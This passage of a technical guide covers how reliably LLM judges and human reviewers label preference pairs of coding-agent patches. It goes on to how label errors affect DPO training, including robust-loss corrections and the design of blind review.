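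Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but in only 73% of those it had written itself. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting affects the judges. A stronger model may also make subtler mistakes.

These scores are from 2025 models judging short programs. Shen and colleagues had three current models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, review the 90 patches to Django, a large project. The models reviewed the patches one at a time, at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. They could read the whole project and run their own tests. They accepted between 45% (Opus at high effort) and 78% (Haiku at low effort) of the wrong patches. At every setting, Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches, so nearly all its errors were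 accepting wrong ones. A judge like this is less useful for pairs than its overall accuracy suggests, because it may find nothing wrong with either attempt.

Some of those acceptances may have been right, because the tests used to label the patches may check for behaviour that the issues don't require. In every setting, the models accepted the fewest wrong patches when the issue clearly required the tested behaviour.

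Judges' errors can also grow as the agent improves. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash patches that 35 versions of a coding agent had written for the same 250 issues. The judges saw only the project's name, the issue and the patch. They were more likely to accept a patch that had failed its tests if it came from a more capable agent, even after Li accounted for the task. The same was true with a second agent framework. False failures may explain part of this, because a strong agent's failed patch is more likely to be a correct one that the tests wrongly rejected. Either way, a judge's error rate on old versions of an agent is a poor guide to its error rate on new ones. When Li used error rates from old versions to correct judges' scores for new versions, the average error in comparing versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

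### Model judges on what developers prefer

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether model judges prefer the same answers as developers. Its framework, TRACE, uses real choices developers made between two model answers, with 500 choices from each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing code on instruction and answering coding questions in a chat. The study measured how well thirteen judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, predicted those choices.

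The best judges were only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance on pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped. Accuracies over all pairs are much lower, and many are below the 50% expected from guessing, because they count inconsistent verdicts as wrong. GPT-5's results in the chat setting show this. It was right on 62.32% of order-consistent pairs and 51.6% of all pairs, which fits 258 correct verdicts out of 414 consistent pairs and 500 pairs in total.

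This also lowers chance accuracy from 50% to 25%. A judge that tossed a coin each time would choose the same answer in both orders half the time, and that answer would be right half the time. The counts of consistent pairs below follow from the published percentages for the chat setting.

| Judge | Consistent pairs, out of 500 | Correct among consistent pairs | Correct among all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
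| GPT-5 mini | 439 | 65.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 414 | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 208 | 66.8% | 27.8% |
| Atla Selene 1 | 181 | 67.4% | 24.4% |

Atla Selene 1, a model trained for judging, has the best score on consistent pairs, but it gave a consistent verdict on only 181 pairs. GPT-5 mini would be far more useful in a pipeline. The judges' overall figures can't be compared directly with those of reward models. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its result, and guessing would give 50%.

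To see why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues listed qualities on which the answers differed and had a model mark which answer was stronger on each. They then fitted separate statistical models to the developers' choices and to each judge's, and found clearly different weights for eight qualities. In code completion, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code did what was expected, and less to whether it was clear and explicit. Judges also gave less weight than developers to clarity in edits. In chat, judges favoured longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones and cared more about details specific to their problem.

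A judge can score 82% on contest code and do little better than chance at predicting a developer's preference, partly because the prompt may not contain everything the developer's choice depends on. Whether a contest solution is correct depends only on the problem and the code, and both are in the prompt. A judge can trace the code on an example or look for an input that breaks it, which is probably why reasoning helps so much. A developer's choice may also depend on the team's conventions or on what the developer meant to write next, and reasoning can't recover these if they aren't in the prompt. A patch to a large project is somewhere in between, because its correctness may depend on code the judge never opens.

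Developers' choices are also hard for other people to predict, and experts often disagree about style. In TRACE, the majority view of human annotators matched the original developer's choice 83% of the time for completions, 67% for edits and 70% for chat. Each figure comes from only 30 examples, and the 95% interval around 67% is about 49% to 81%, so it is unclear how far model judges trail people.

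### Checking a judge before paying reviewers

**Position swaps.** The judge should see every pair in both orders, and the team should record which attempt won rather than which position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates four outcomes:

- The same attempt wins both times, which gives a usable proposal.
- The same position wins both times, so the preferred attempt changes and the pair has no usable label.
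- The judge picks a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other, which is a weak preference at best.
- The judge calls a tie both times, and the pair can go.

Four judges compared pairs of text summaries twice, with the order swapped the second time. Depending on the judge, the summary in the same position won both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. Judging code can be just as difficult. In *WitnessGym* (2026), two judges had to tell real patches from artificial ones. One chose the same patch in both orders only 64% of the time, and the other only 68%.

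If the running example has 4,000 same-outcome pairs, judging each pair in both orders takes 8,000 calls. An Opus review at high effort cost an average of 12 cents in the Django experiment, and at that price the calls would cost $960 (again an illustrative figure).

If a judge's verdict changes when the order of a pair is swapped, the cause may be the order or chance. To tell which, the team can rerun a few hundred pairs without changing anything. If the verdicts change about as often as they do after a swap, the judge is mostly inconsistent, and a majority vote over several runs may help. If they stay the same, the order is causing the changes, and more runs in the same order will only repeat the bias. The amount of randomness varies widely. *WitnessGym* reports that repeated verdicts on single patches agreed only about 60% of the time, while Shen and colleagues repeated 20 Opus reviews and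 saw no change. However, a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 16%.

To test whether length and comments affect a model judge's verdict, the team alters the text of an attempt without changing what the code does, then runs the judge again. It might rename variables, lengthen the agent's closing message, or give a broken version of `parse_date` a comment saying that it returns `None` for empty input. The verdict should stay the same. Adding unnecessary code is not a fair test of length, because the labelling standard penalises unrequested changes.

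Jiang and colleagues report in the July 2026 version of their benchmark that every judge they tested was sensitive to changes such as new variable names and misleading comments. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models often work out what code does from the natural language around it instead of following the code, which is a likely reason for this sensitivity. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling the judge to write test cases before scoring doesn't solve the problem.

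Removing all comments also lowered judges' average accuracy on CodeJudgeBench, from 70.3% to 69.3%. Judges did best, at 71.4%, when they saw the full response with its explanation. Li randomly varied whether judges saw agents' closing messages and found no sign that the messages led judges to accept more failed patches.

A judge can be consistent and still wrong, so the team also needs pairs for which it already knows the winner. It can make these with the bug-insertion method that Paul and colleagues used for training pairs, with a single bug in each pair. Other pairs should differ only by a harmless edit, to show whether the judge reacts to defects or to any change.

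Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, ran this kind of check on programs that a contest had accepted. Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly at telling accepted programs from rejected ones, scoring 0.70 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. But Claude was clearly better at detecting the inserted bugs, scoring 0.84 to Gemini's 0.75. A team that compared the two only on overall accuracy would have missed this. Giving judges the full problem statement instead of just the problem's identifier raised their scores at telling accepted programs from rejected ones by 0.13 to 0.30.

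Known answers should come from private or very recent issues where possible. When Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the text of 67 public issues, it reproduced every new line of the official fix for 38 of them. Reviews that relied on remembered fixes accepted 71% of the wrong patches, while the other reviews accepted 46%. Harder patches may account for some of that difference, but a judge's results on famous issues may not carry over to a company's own code.

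The team should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compared a judge with 292 human labels before using it. People agreed with every acceptance, but the judge accepted only 64.6% of the solutions that people found acceptable. A team with such a judge can trust its acceptances but should treat its rejections as undecided.

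## How many wrong labels training can tolerate

A team should decide what share of wrong labels it can accept before it decides how much to review. Suppose that 12% of the 10,000 labels in the running example are wrong, the rate worked out above for the pass-fail pairs. A reviewer who reads pairs at random will then overturn about one in eight. If training can tolerate 15% wrong labels, the team doesn't need to correct any. To reach 10%, it must correct 200 labels, which means reading about 1,700 pairs. To reach 5%, it must correct 700, which means reading about 5,800 (all figures are illustrative). Picking out doubtful pairs to review would reduce the reading needed for either target.

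### What a wrong label does to the gradient

In standard DPO the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the labelled winner's score minus the labelled loser's. Gradient descent raises $\Delta$ with a weight of $\sigma(-\Delta)$. At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. If a random 12% of labels are wrong, the average weight towards the true winner is $0.88\times0.5-0.12\times0.5=0.38$. Training therefore starts in the right direction, at 76% of the speed it would have with clean labels.

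Wrong labels gain influence as the model learns. When the true winner leads by 2 points, each correct label pushes the lead up with a strength of 0.12, and each wrong label pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. There are about seven correct labels for each wrong one, so the pushes cancel, and over many similar pairs the lead stops growing at $\log(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2 points. The model still ranks the attempts correctly, but by a smaller margin than it would with clean labels.

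That is an average, and a dataset normally contains each pair only once. A large model can memorise a wrong label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that mislabelled pairs are often among those that DPO weights most heavily.

### Two corrections for a known flip rate

Write $\ell(\Delta)$ for the standard loss and $\varepsilon$ for the flip rate, the probability that a label is the wrong way round. *Conservative DPO* mixes the loss for the label with the loss for its opposite. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit it to a 2023 note by Mitchell, and propose *robust DPO*, which subtracts the opposite loss and rescales the result:

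$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The table gives the loss and the push towards the labelled winner for a pair on which the model scores the true winner 2 points higher than the loser, with $\varepsilon=0.12$. It shows the values first for a correct label ($\Delta=2$) and then for a wrong one ($\Delta=-2$).

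| Method | Loss, correct label | Push, correct label | Loss, wrong label | Push, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.13 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.89 | 0.76 |
| Robust DPO | −0.19 | 0.28 | 2.44 | 1.04 |

Under conservative DPO, a correct label stops increasing the lead at 2 points, the lead that corresponds to 88% certainty in the label. This limits memorisation but doesn't correct the flipped labels in the data. Over many similar pairs, the lead settles at about 1.3 points, lower than with standard DPO.

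Robust DPO cancels the effect of wrong labels on average. With 88% correct labels and 12% wrong ones, its expected loss is $0.88\times(-0.19)+0.12\times2.44$, or about 0.13, which is the loss a clean label would give. The expected gradient also matches that of a clean label.

The trouble comes from the divisor, which is only 0.10 at a flip rate of 45%. The same pair then has a loss of −8.9 with a correct label and 11.1 with a wrong one. The average is still 0.13, but the large positive and negative losses nearly cancel to produce it, so a small batch of pairs can push the model in almost any direction. Errors in the assumed rate also matter more. Assuming 15% when the true rate is 12% changes the divisor from 0.76 to 0.70, while assuming 48% instead of 45% cuts it from 0.10 to 0.04. At 50% the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. A team can drop the divisor without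 changing the best solution, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note, but then the useful part of the signal shrinks while the noise stays.

More data can make up for randomly flipped labels. For a simplified model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped, and falls with the square root of the number of pairs. Keeping the bound constant takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 1.7 times at 12% and 25 times at 40%. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find the same scaling by a different method. By this rule, 10,000 pairs with 12% random flips give the same bound as about 5,800 clean ones.

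Both corrections need the flip rate. An audit sample can supply an estimate, but Wang and colleagues think an exact figure is unrealistic and propose a loss, UDPO, that in theory still finds the right solution when the assumed rate is too high:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}}=-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

At an assumed error rate of 12%, a pair whose labelled winner is 2 points behind gets a push of 0.38 instead of 0.88, and one that is 4 points behind gets 0.10 instead of 0.98. Labels that the model strongly contradicts therefore have little effect on training. Some of those labels will be right, so this protection against wrong labels also weakens the correction of the model's worst mistakes.

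### What happened when researchers flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found that additional wrong labels do more harm when errors are already common. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO to write summaries and chat answers, and used a much larger reward model to define the correct labels, so they knew the true error rate. Below 30% errors, each extra 10 percentage points of errors lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% errors but made it worse at 50%. Strengthening DPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model generally did not reduce the harm from wrong labels.

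Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, again with chat answers and summaries. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random and used GPT-5 to compare each trained model's answers with those of its starting model. The table shows win rates averaged over the two models and two datasets.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
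| Standard DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| Robust DPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| UDPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

Standard DPO lost 7 points when the first 20% of labels were flipped and another 10 when the next 20% were flipped. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) reports a loss of 8.7% on a chat benchmark with 20% of labels flipped at random. Conservative DPO barely helped, as the arithmetic above suggests.

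The data in the first column already contain errors. Im and Li cite an estimate that 25% to 30% of the labels in Anthropic's chat dataset, one of the two used here, are wrong. Random flips also correct some of these labels, so flipping a share $f$ of labels changes an error rate of $e$ to $e+f-2ef$. If $e$ is 25%, the three columns have error rates of about 25%, 35% and 45% on that dataset. The existing errors may be why robust DPO and UDPO did better even without added flips. They also mean that the table provides little evidence about the step from 12% to 5%.

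Flipped labels also made reward models worse. Wang and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 20 answers from the starting model. In the worst case, Qwen on chat data with 40% of the labels flipped, the chosen answer beat the starting model's default answer only 43.9% of the time, so using the default answer would have been better.

Training can also tolerate more wrong labels when the winners and losers are more distinct. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements expressing or rejecting a given attitude, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. Accuracy held up until the flip rate was high when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, but fell at much lower flip rates when they were close together. Two passing patches that differ only in scope probably also have similar representations, so same-outcome pairs may need cleaner labels than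 pass-fail pairs.

None of these noise experiments involved training a coding agent. Their examples are short texts, while an agent's attempt can run to dozens of steps, so the percentages should be tested on coding agents before anyone applies them there.

### Errors that all point the same way

The flips in these experiments didn't favour any particular kind of answer, but the errors of a judge that tends to prefer longer patches do. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,500 of the 10,000 pairs compare a clean fix with a longer patch that makes unrequested changes. The judge picks the longer patch in 1,200 of them and makes no other mistakes. The overall label error rate is 12%, as with random flips, but 80% of the labels on those 1,500 pairs are wrong.

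The next table shows the chance that most of the labels bearing on a question are wrong, treating each label as independent.

| Source of errors | 3 pairs | 11 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 12% wrong | 4% | 0.1% |
| Biased judge, 80% wrong | 90% | 99% |

With more pairs, correct labels outnumber random errors more reliably, so those errors become harmless. But more pairs labeled by the biased judge make the agent more certain to learn to pad its patches.

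The corrections can't fix this, because they apply a single flip rate to both directions. On the affected pairs, standard DPO would learn that the longer patch wins 80% of the time. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon=0.12$ would raise that to $(0.80-0.12)/0.76$, or 89%, strengthening the mistake. Conservative DPO would lower it to 73%, which still favours the wrong patch. UDPO allows the flip rate to vary between pairs, but only if it stays below 50% on every pair.

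Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, analyse the case where the chance of a flipped label depends on the pair and on which attempt should have won. They prove that suitable weights on the training pairs could cancel the distortion from flipped labels, and that under ideal conditions a set of clean labels is enough to learn those weights. But their experiments flip labels at random, so it is unclear how well this works against a biased judge. A team is better off setting a separate limit on wrong labels for each type of pair and each known bias than relying on one overall percentage.

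### Removing suspect pairs instead of correcting them

A team could try cleaning its labels automatically instead of reviewing them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of doing this on four chat datasets, mostly by training Llama3-8B with DPO on the data before and after cleaning. The most consistent method scored both answers with six public reward models and removed a pair if more than half of the models scored the answer labelled worse higher than the other. This raised the average quality score of the trained model's answers on all four datasets, while removing pairs based on GPT-4o's judgment alone raised it on three.

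Flipping the suspect labels worked worse than removing the pairs. On a safety dataset, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removal and 3.2 after flipping. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs from another dataset and found that many had vague or incomplete prompts, which changing the label could not fix. Some of the flagged labels were already correct. For coding pairs, this suggests that disagreement between evaluators is a reason to drop a pair or show it to a reviewer, and that only a reviewer should reverse the label.

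Yeh and Li report that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but their results vary a good deal. On one dataset, filtering by the gap between reward scores lowered the average score at every removal level from 10% to 40%. They also had no correct labels for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the removed labels were wrong. In a coding dataset, automatic removal could easily remove the hard but correctly labelled pairs.

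### What reinforcement learning needs from a reward model

The best evidence from coding agents is about the quality of the reward model, not the number of flipped labels. Shum and colleagues measured the two faults of the reward model that picked good attempts but made reinforcement learning collapse. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, was 0.095 lower than the working model's. Its calibration error, the gap between its scores and the actual success rates, was three times as large.

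Choosing among eight finished attempts only requires that a good one gets the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses all eight scores as rewards, so giving a failed attempt too high a score trains the agent to repeat it.

Shum and colleagues then trained agents with different rewards. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with test results alone solved 51.8% of tasks, and the one trained with test results plus the score of their final reward model solved 54.8%. An agent trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 21.0% of a multilingual set of coding tasks, against 33.3% with test results alone, and 15.0% of a set of command-line tasks, against 30.0%. That reward model also had a lower AUC, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two faults.

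Increasing the training data from 25,000 to 100,000 labelled attempts did little to help the reward model pick the best attempt, but it made the model better at telling successful attempts from failed ones and improved its calibration. A team that checks only how well its reward model picks the best attempt could therefore stop adding data too early, or miss damage from wrong labels. All the labels in this study came from tests, so more labels would not remove consistent errors in the tests.

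### Setting a target with a small training run

Since nobody has published a safe error rate for coding agents that a team could simply adopt, it should measure its own:

1. Decide how large a loss is acceptable, for example 3 percentage points of solved tasks compared with clean labels.
2. Train on about 2,000 pairs with the labels as they are, then again with 10% and 20% of them flipped at random. Keep the pairs, the number of steps and all settings the same.
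3. Repeat each run with at least three random seeds, and test every agent on the same unseen tasks. On 500 tasks a single score has a standard error of about 2 points, so one run per setting can easily mislead.
4. Run a second series that changes labels only in favour of the longer patch, and record patch length as well as solved tasks.

The team can start with labels that contain errors. If 12% are already wrong, flipping 10% of all labels at random raises the error rate to 19.6%. Suppose this lowers the share of tasks solved by 2.3 percentage points, or about 0.3 points for each added point of errors (illustrative, like the other results here). In the chat experiments, each added point of errors did more damage at higher error rates. If the same holds for the agent, the existing 12% reduces the share of tasks solved by at most about 3.6 points, and a team willing to lose 3 points can set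 its target error rate at 10%.

This is probably conservative for random errors, because the full 10,000 pairs will average out more of them than 2,000 can, but it leaves no such margin for systematic errors. If wrongly favouring the longer patch in 5% of the pairs already makes the agent's patches noticeably longer, the team needs a second, stricter limit for that error, perhaps 2% of all pairs, even when the overall error rate is below 10%.

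## Setting up the human review

The team in the running example can accept 10% wrong labels overall, and perhaps 2% that wrongly favour the longer patch. To check whether its 10,000 pairs meet those limits, it needs reviewers who choose the right winner more often than the evaluator does. But developers also miss faults, and they tend to follow suggestions they have seen, so the review setup affects the error rate the team measures.

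### Reviewing one pair

Reviewers should know the programming language and the kind of project, but experience isn't enough. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and gave the programs to 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. Without help, the developers typically found half of the faults.

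A trial on pairs with known winners is a better test. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 16, someone who guesses has less than a 1% chance of passing. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance, but one who is right only 80% of the time still has a 63% chance. The trial screens out people who guess, but the team has to keep checking the reviewers who pass.

The reviewer first sees the issue, the project as it was before the fix, and the two patches in random order as A and B. The screen hides the evaluator's choice, the agents' closing messages and the results of the issue's tests, which would reveal the evaluator's choice in every pass-fail pair. It also hides the official fix at this stage, because a valid patch can look wrong if it differs from that fix. The labelling standard compares failed attempts by their progress, so the reviewer can also see the trajectories. These are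 available for every pair, because showing them only for failed attempts would reveal the test results.

Next, the reviewer runs the code. The team should supply an environment with both patches installed, so that nobody spends half an hour on set-up. The reviewer reproduces the bug on the original code, repeats the steps with each patch, and tries at least one case that the issue implies but doesn't spell out. For `parse_date`, the reviewer could check that a valid date still parses.

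The reviewer chooses one of four verdicts: A, B, tie, or neither acceptable. A reviewer who chooses "neither acceptable" also records which attempt got closer, if one did. The table shows what follows when the evaluator chose A.

| Reviewer's verdict | Result |
|---|---|
| A | The label stays |
| B | The reviewer overturns the label |
| Tie | The team drops the pair |
| Neither acceptable, A closer | The label stays |
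| Neither acceptable, B closer | The reviewer overturns the label |
| Neither acceptable, no clear difference | The team drops the pair |

Before the review starts, the team should decide whether dropped pairs count as label errors. The reviewer can use a separate button to send back pairs that the labelling standard excludes for other reasons, such as a broken environment.

The reviewer records the verdict, the first criterion on which the attempts differ, the evidence, and a confidence of low, medium or high. The evidence should be something another person can reproduce, such as an input and the output each patch gives. Low confidence is a reason to get a second opinion, though a reviewer can be highly confident and still be wrong.

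When two reviewers disagree, a senior developer reproduces their evidence and decides. The team keeps the original verdicts to measure agreement later. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement in *WhoSaidIt* to relabel short texts in eleven languages. One annotator per language judged each text before anyone considered a model's answer. A senior expert then checked a random sample of labels and selected cases where the model and the annotator disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

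That last rule doesn't work as well for preference pairs. It protected a person's judgment, but here the original label comes from the evaluator, so keeping it by default would hide some of the evaluator's mistakes. If the senior developer can't settle a contested pair, the team should drop the pair.

### Approving the evaluator's choice or judging blind

In a simpler review, the reviewer sees the evaluator's choice from the start and approves or overturns it. This gives the reviewer a specific claim to check, but the record of an approval doesn't show how carefully the reviewer checked it. In a blind review, the reviewer commits to a verdict before seeing the evaluator's choice.

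Suppose the team reviews 1,000 pairs, 120 of which have wrong labels. Blind reviewers choose the right winner 90% of the time. Reviewers who see the evaluator's choice first catch only 40% of the wrong labels, but they overturn only 1% of the right ones. These figures are illustrative, and the example leaves out ties.

| Design | Labels overturned | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or overturn the evaluator's choice | 57 | 81 |
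| One blind reviewer decides | 196 | 100 |
| A second blind reviewer must confirm each overturn | 106 | 32 |

With a single reviewer, both designs give a misleading error rate. The true rate is 12%, but the estimate is 5.7% with approval and 19.6% with blind review. The blind estimate is too high because the reviewer wrongly overturns 10% of the 880 correct labels, which adds 88 false errors. If the team replaced the evaluator's labels with the blind verdicts, the error rate would fall only from 12% to 10%.

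Having a second person judge the 196 disputed pairs removes most of those mistakes for about 20% more work. If the team overturns a label only when both reviewers reject it, the apparent error rate becomes 10.6%, fairly close to the true rate. This calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. On hard pairs they often make the same mistakes, so the real gain will be smaller. The second reviewer shouldn't know which pairs are in dispute, so the team should mix in some undisputed ones.

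After both verdicts are in, the team can reveal the evaluator's choice, the test results and the official fix. Reviewers may then change their minds, but the form should store the new verdict beside the old one. The team should use the blind verdicts to measure agreement.

### How strongly suggestions influence people

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how labels suggested by a language model affect annotators. In their preregistered experiment, 410 annotators recruited online read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and tagged them with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, producing more than 7,000 annotations. Some annotators saw the model's labels and some didn't.

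The suggestions did not save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected them to. On the New York excerpts, annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. They may have spent part of the extra time on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers.

Seeing GPT-4's suggestions moved annotators' labels much closer to the model's. When annotators didn't see the suggestions, a majority of five applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When they did, a majority applied 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the effect. Taking a majority of five didn't either, because all five had seen the same suggestions.

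Showing people GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look better than it was. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A team that measures its evaluator against labels that reviewers only approved could overestimate it in the same way.

These were subjective text tasks, and even unaided annotators often disagreed about them. Code reviewers can run the code and find that a suggestion is wrong, so suggestions probably influence their judgments of correctness less. The influence may be just as strong for scope and maintainability, where reviewers have no output to check against.

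A model's suggestions seem to influence even experts. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had four policy experts assign topics to interview transcripts. Experts who saw a model's suggestions agreed with 71% of its labels, compared with 44% for experts who didn't. They also worked 2.3 times as fast. But there were only four transcripts, and one expert read each transcript with suggestions while a different expert read it without them, so some of the gap may come from differences between the experts.

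### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes a large review in which reviewers made their first judgments independently. OpenAI wanted to know how many tasks were broken in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from changes to real projects. A task counted as broken if, for example, its tests required details that the prompt didn't mention, or let incomplete solutions pass.

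The audit started with the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

- **Agents supervised by a researcher.** Coding agents inspected each project, ran tests and studied why models had failed. They did this several times per task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken.
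- **Software engineers.** Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, after training on the benchmark's goals, the types of fault and difficult cases. They first formed their own view from the problem statement, the tests and the official fix, and only then looked at the automated analysis. They gave each task a label and a severity rating based on specific evidence, and passed on disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. This campaign found 249 broken tasks.

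The two counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The engineers' judgments overlapped with 74% of the fault categories the agents had assigned. The biggest difference was in tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. This difference matters for preference pairs because such tests let wrong patches pass.

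OpenAI calls the agents' labelling conservative, which would be right if the engineers' extra findings were real faults, but the engineers could also have been too severe. Every task they saw had already been flagged, and if they knew this, they may have expected to find something wrong. Judging each task independently doesn't remove that expectation. A team can reduce it by mixing randomly chosen pairs into the queue without marking them.

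Nobody in the campaign reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. If, for example, 10% of them were broken, there would be about 45 more, and the engineers' total would rise from 34% of the benchmark to 40%. Reviewing a random sample of the 445 would have given an estimate of how many were broken. Similarly, reviewers who see only suspicious pairs in a preference dataset can correct many labels, but their overturn rate is weak evidence about the rest of the data.

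### How often developers miss faults in code

Tufano and colleagues also tested whether a model's review helps human reviewers. They planted 48 faults in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version of 75 to 528 lines. They then compared 72 reviews. A third were written without help, a third started from a review by GPT-4, and a third started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written this last kind themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

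Developers found a median of 50% of the planted faults, whether they worked alone or started from GPT-4's review. GPT-4's reviews already identified 42% of the faults on average, so the developers who started from them found few more. These developers concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned. Across all reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

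When the supplied review listed every fault, developers' final reviews usually did too, so developers were willing to accept good criticism. The problem was that GPT-4 missed too much. For example, it missed a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. Developers kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 problems that GPT-4 reported. Two outside developers rated the extra problems it raised as less severe than the planted faults. Neither kind of supplied review saved time or made developers more confident.

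The experiment is too small to rule out that GPT-4's review halved or doubled the odds of finding a given fault. The 50% isn't an estimate of the share of bugs reviewers miss in an agent's patch, because coding agents didn't write the programs and most of the planted faults concerned structure, documentation or similar qualities instead of wrong behaviour. Current models would probably find more faults than GPT-4 did.

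No later experiment seems to measure how many bugs developers miss in current agents' patches with and without a model's help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, an October 2026 benchmark of code review agents, still cites these findings to warn against trusting model reviews too much. Experienced people sometimes disagree too. In METR's study, maintainers rejected patches that their own projects had already merged.

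Newer tests suggest which faults model critiques are likely to miss. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in splitting results into pages, in every run. Detection of bugs that took specialist knowledge to recognise ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known points. In all five reviews of it, Claude questioned whether the input was sorted, missed the real bug and declared the function correct.

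These are small experiments, but they suggest that a model's critique helps least when the required behaviour isn't written down. A reviewer from outside the field would probably struggle with the same bugs. Adding the missing requirement to the task description helps both the reviewer and the model. The team should do this before the attempts start, so that it doesn't judge agents by a rule they never saw.

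One clear advantage of models is that they will read code that people skip. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several remarked that an AI reviewer had gone through a paper's code when a human reviewer wouldn't have opened it. But one scientist said an AI reviewer's finding seemed correct and admitted to not having read all the code. In another comment, a scientist reported checking a finding with Claude Code. Verdicts reached this way depend partly on a model, so reviewers should record on the review form how they confirmed the evidence.

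Tufano and colleagues suggest giving developers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. The same order suits preference pairs, with reviewers recording their own assessment before they see the automated critique. The critique should cover both attempts without ranking them, and include an input that demonstrates each alleged bug. Reviewers can then check for the bug by running the input, rather than by judging whether the critique sounds convincing.

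### When the reviewer can't redo the work

A reviewer can write a fix for `parse_date` in a few minutes and compare it with both patches. That isn't possible for the longest tasks that agents now complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. METR defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that it expects an agent to complete half the time. The agent usually finishes much sooner. Time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

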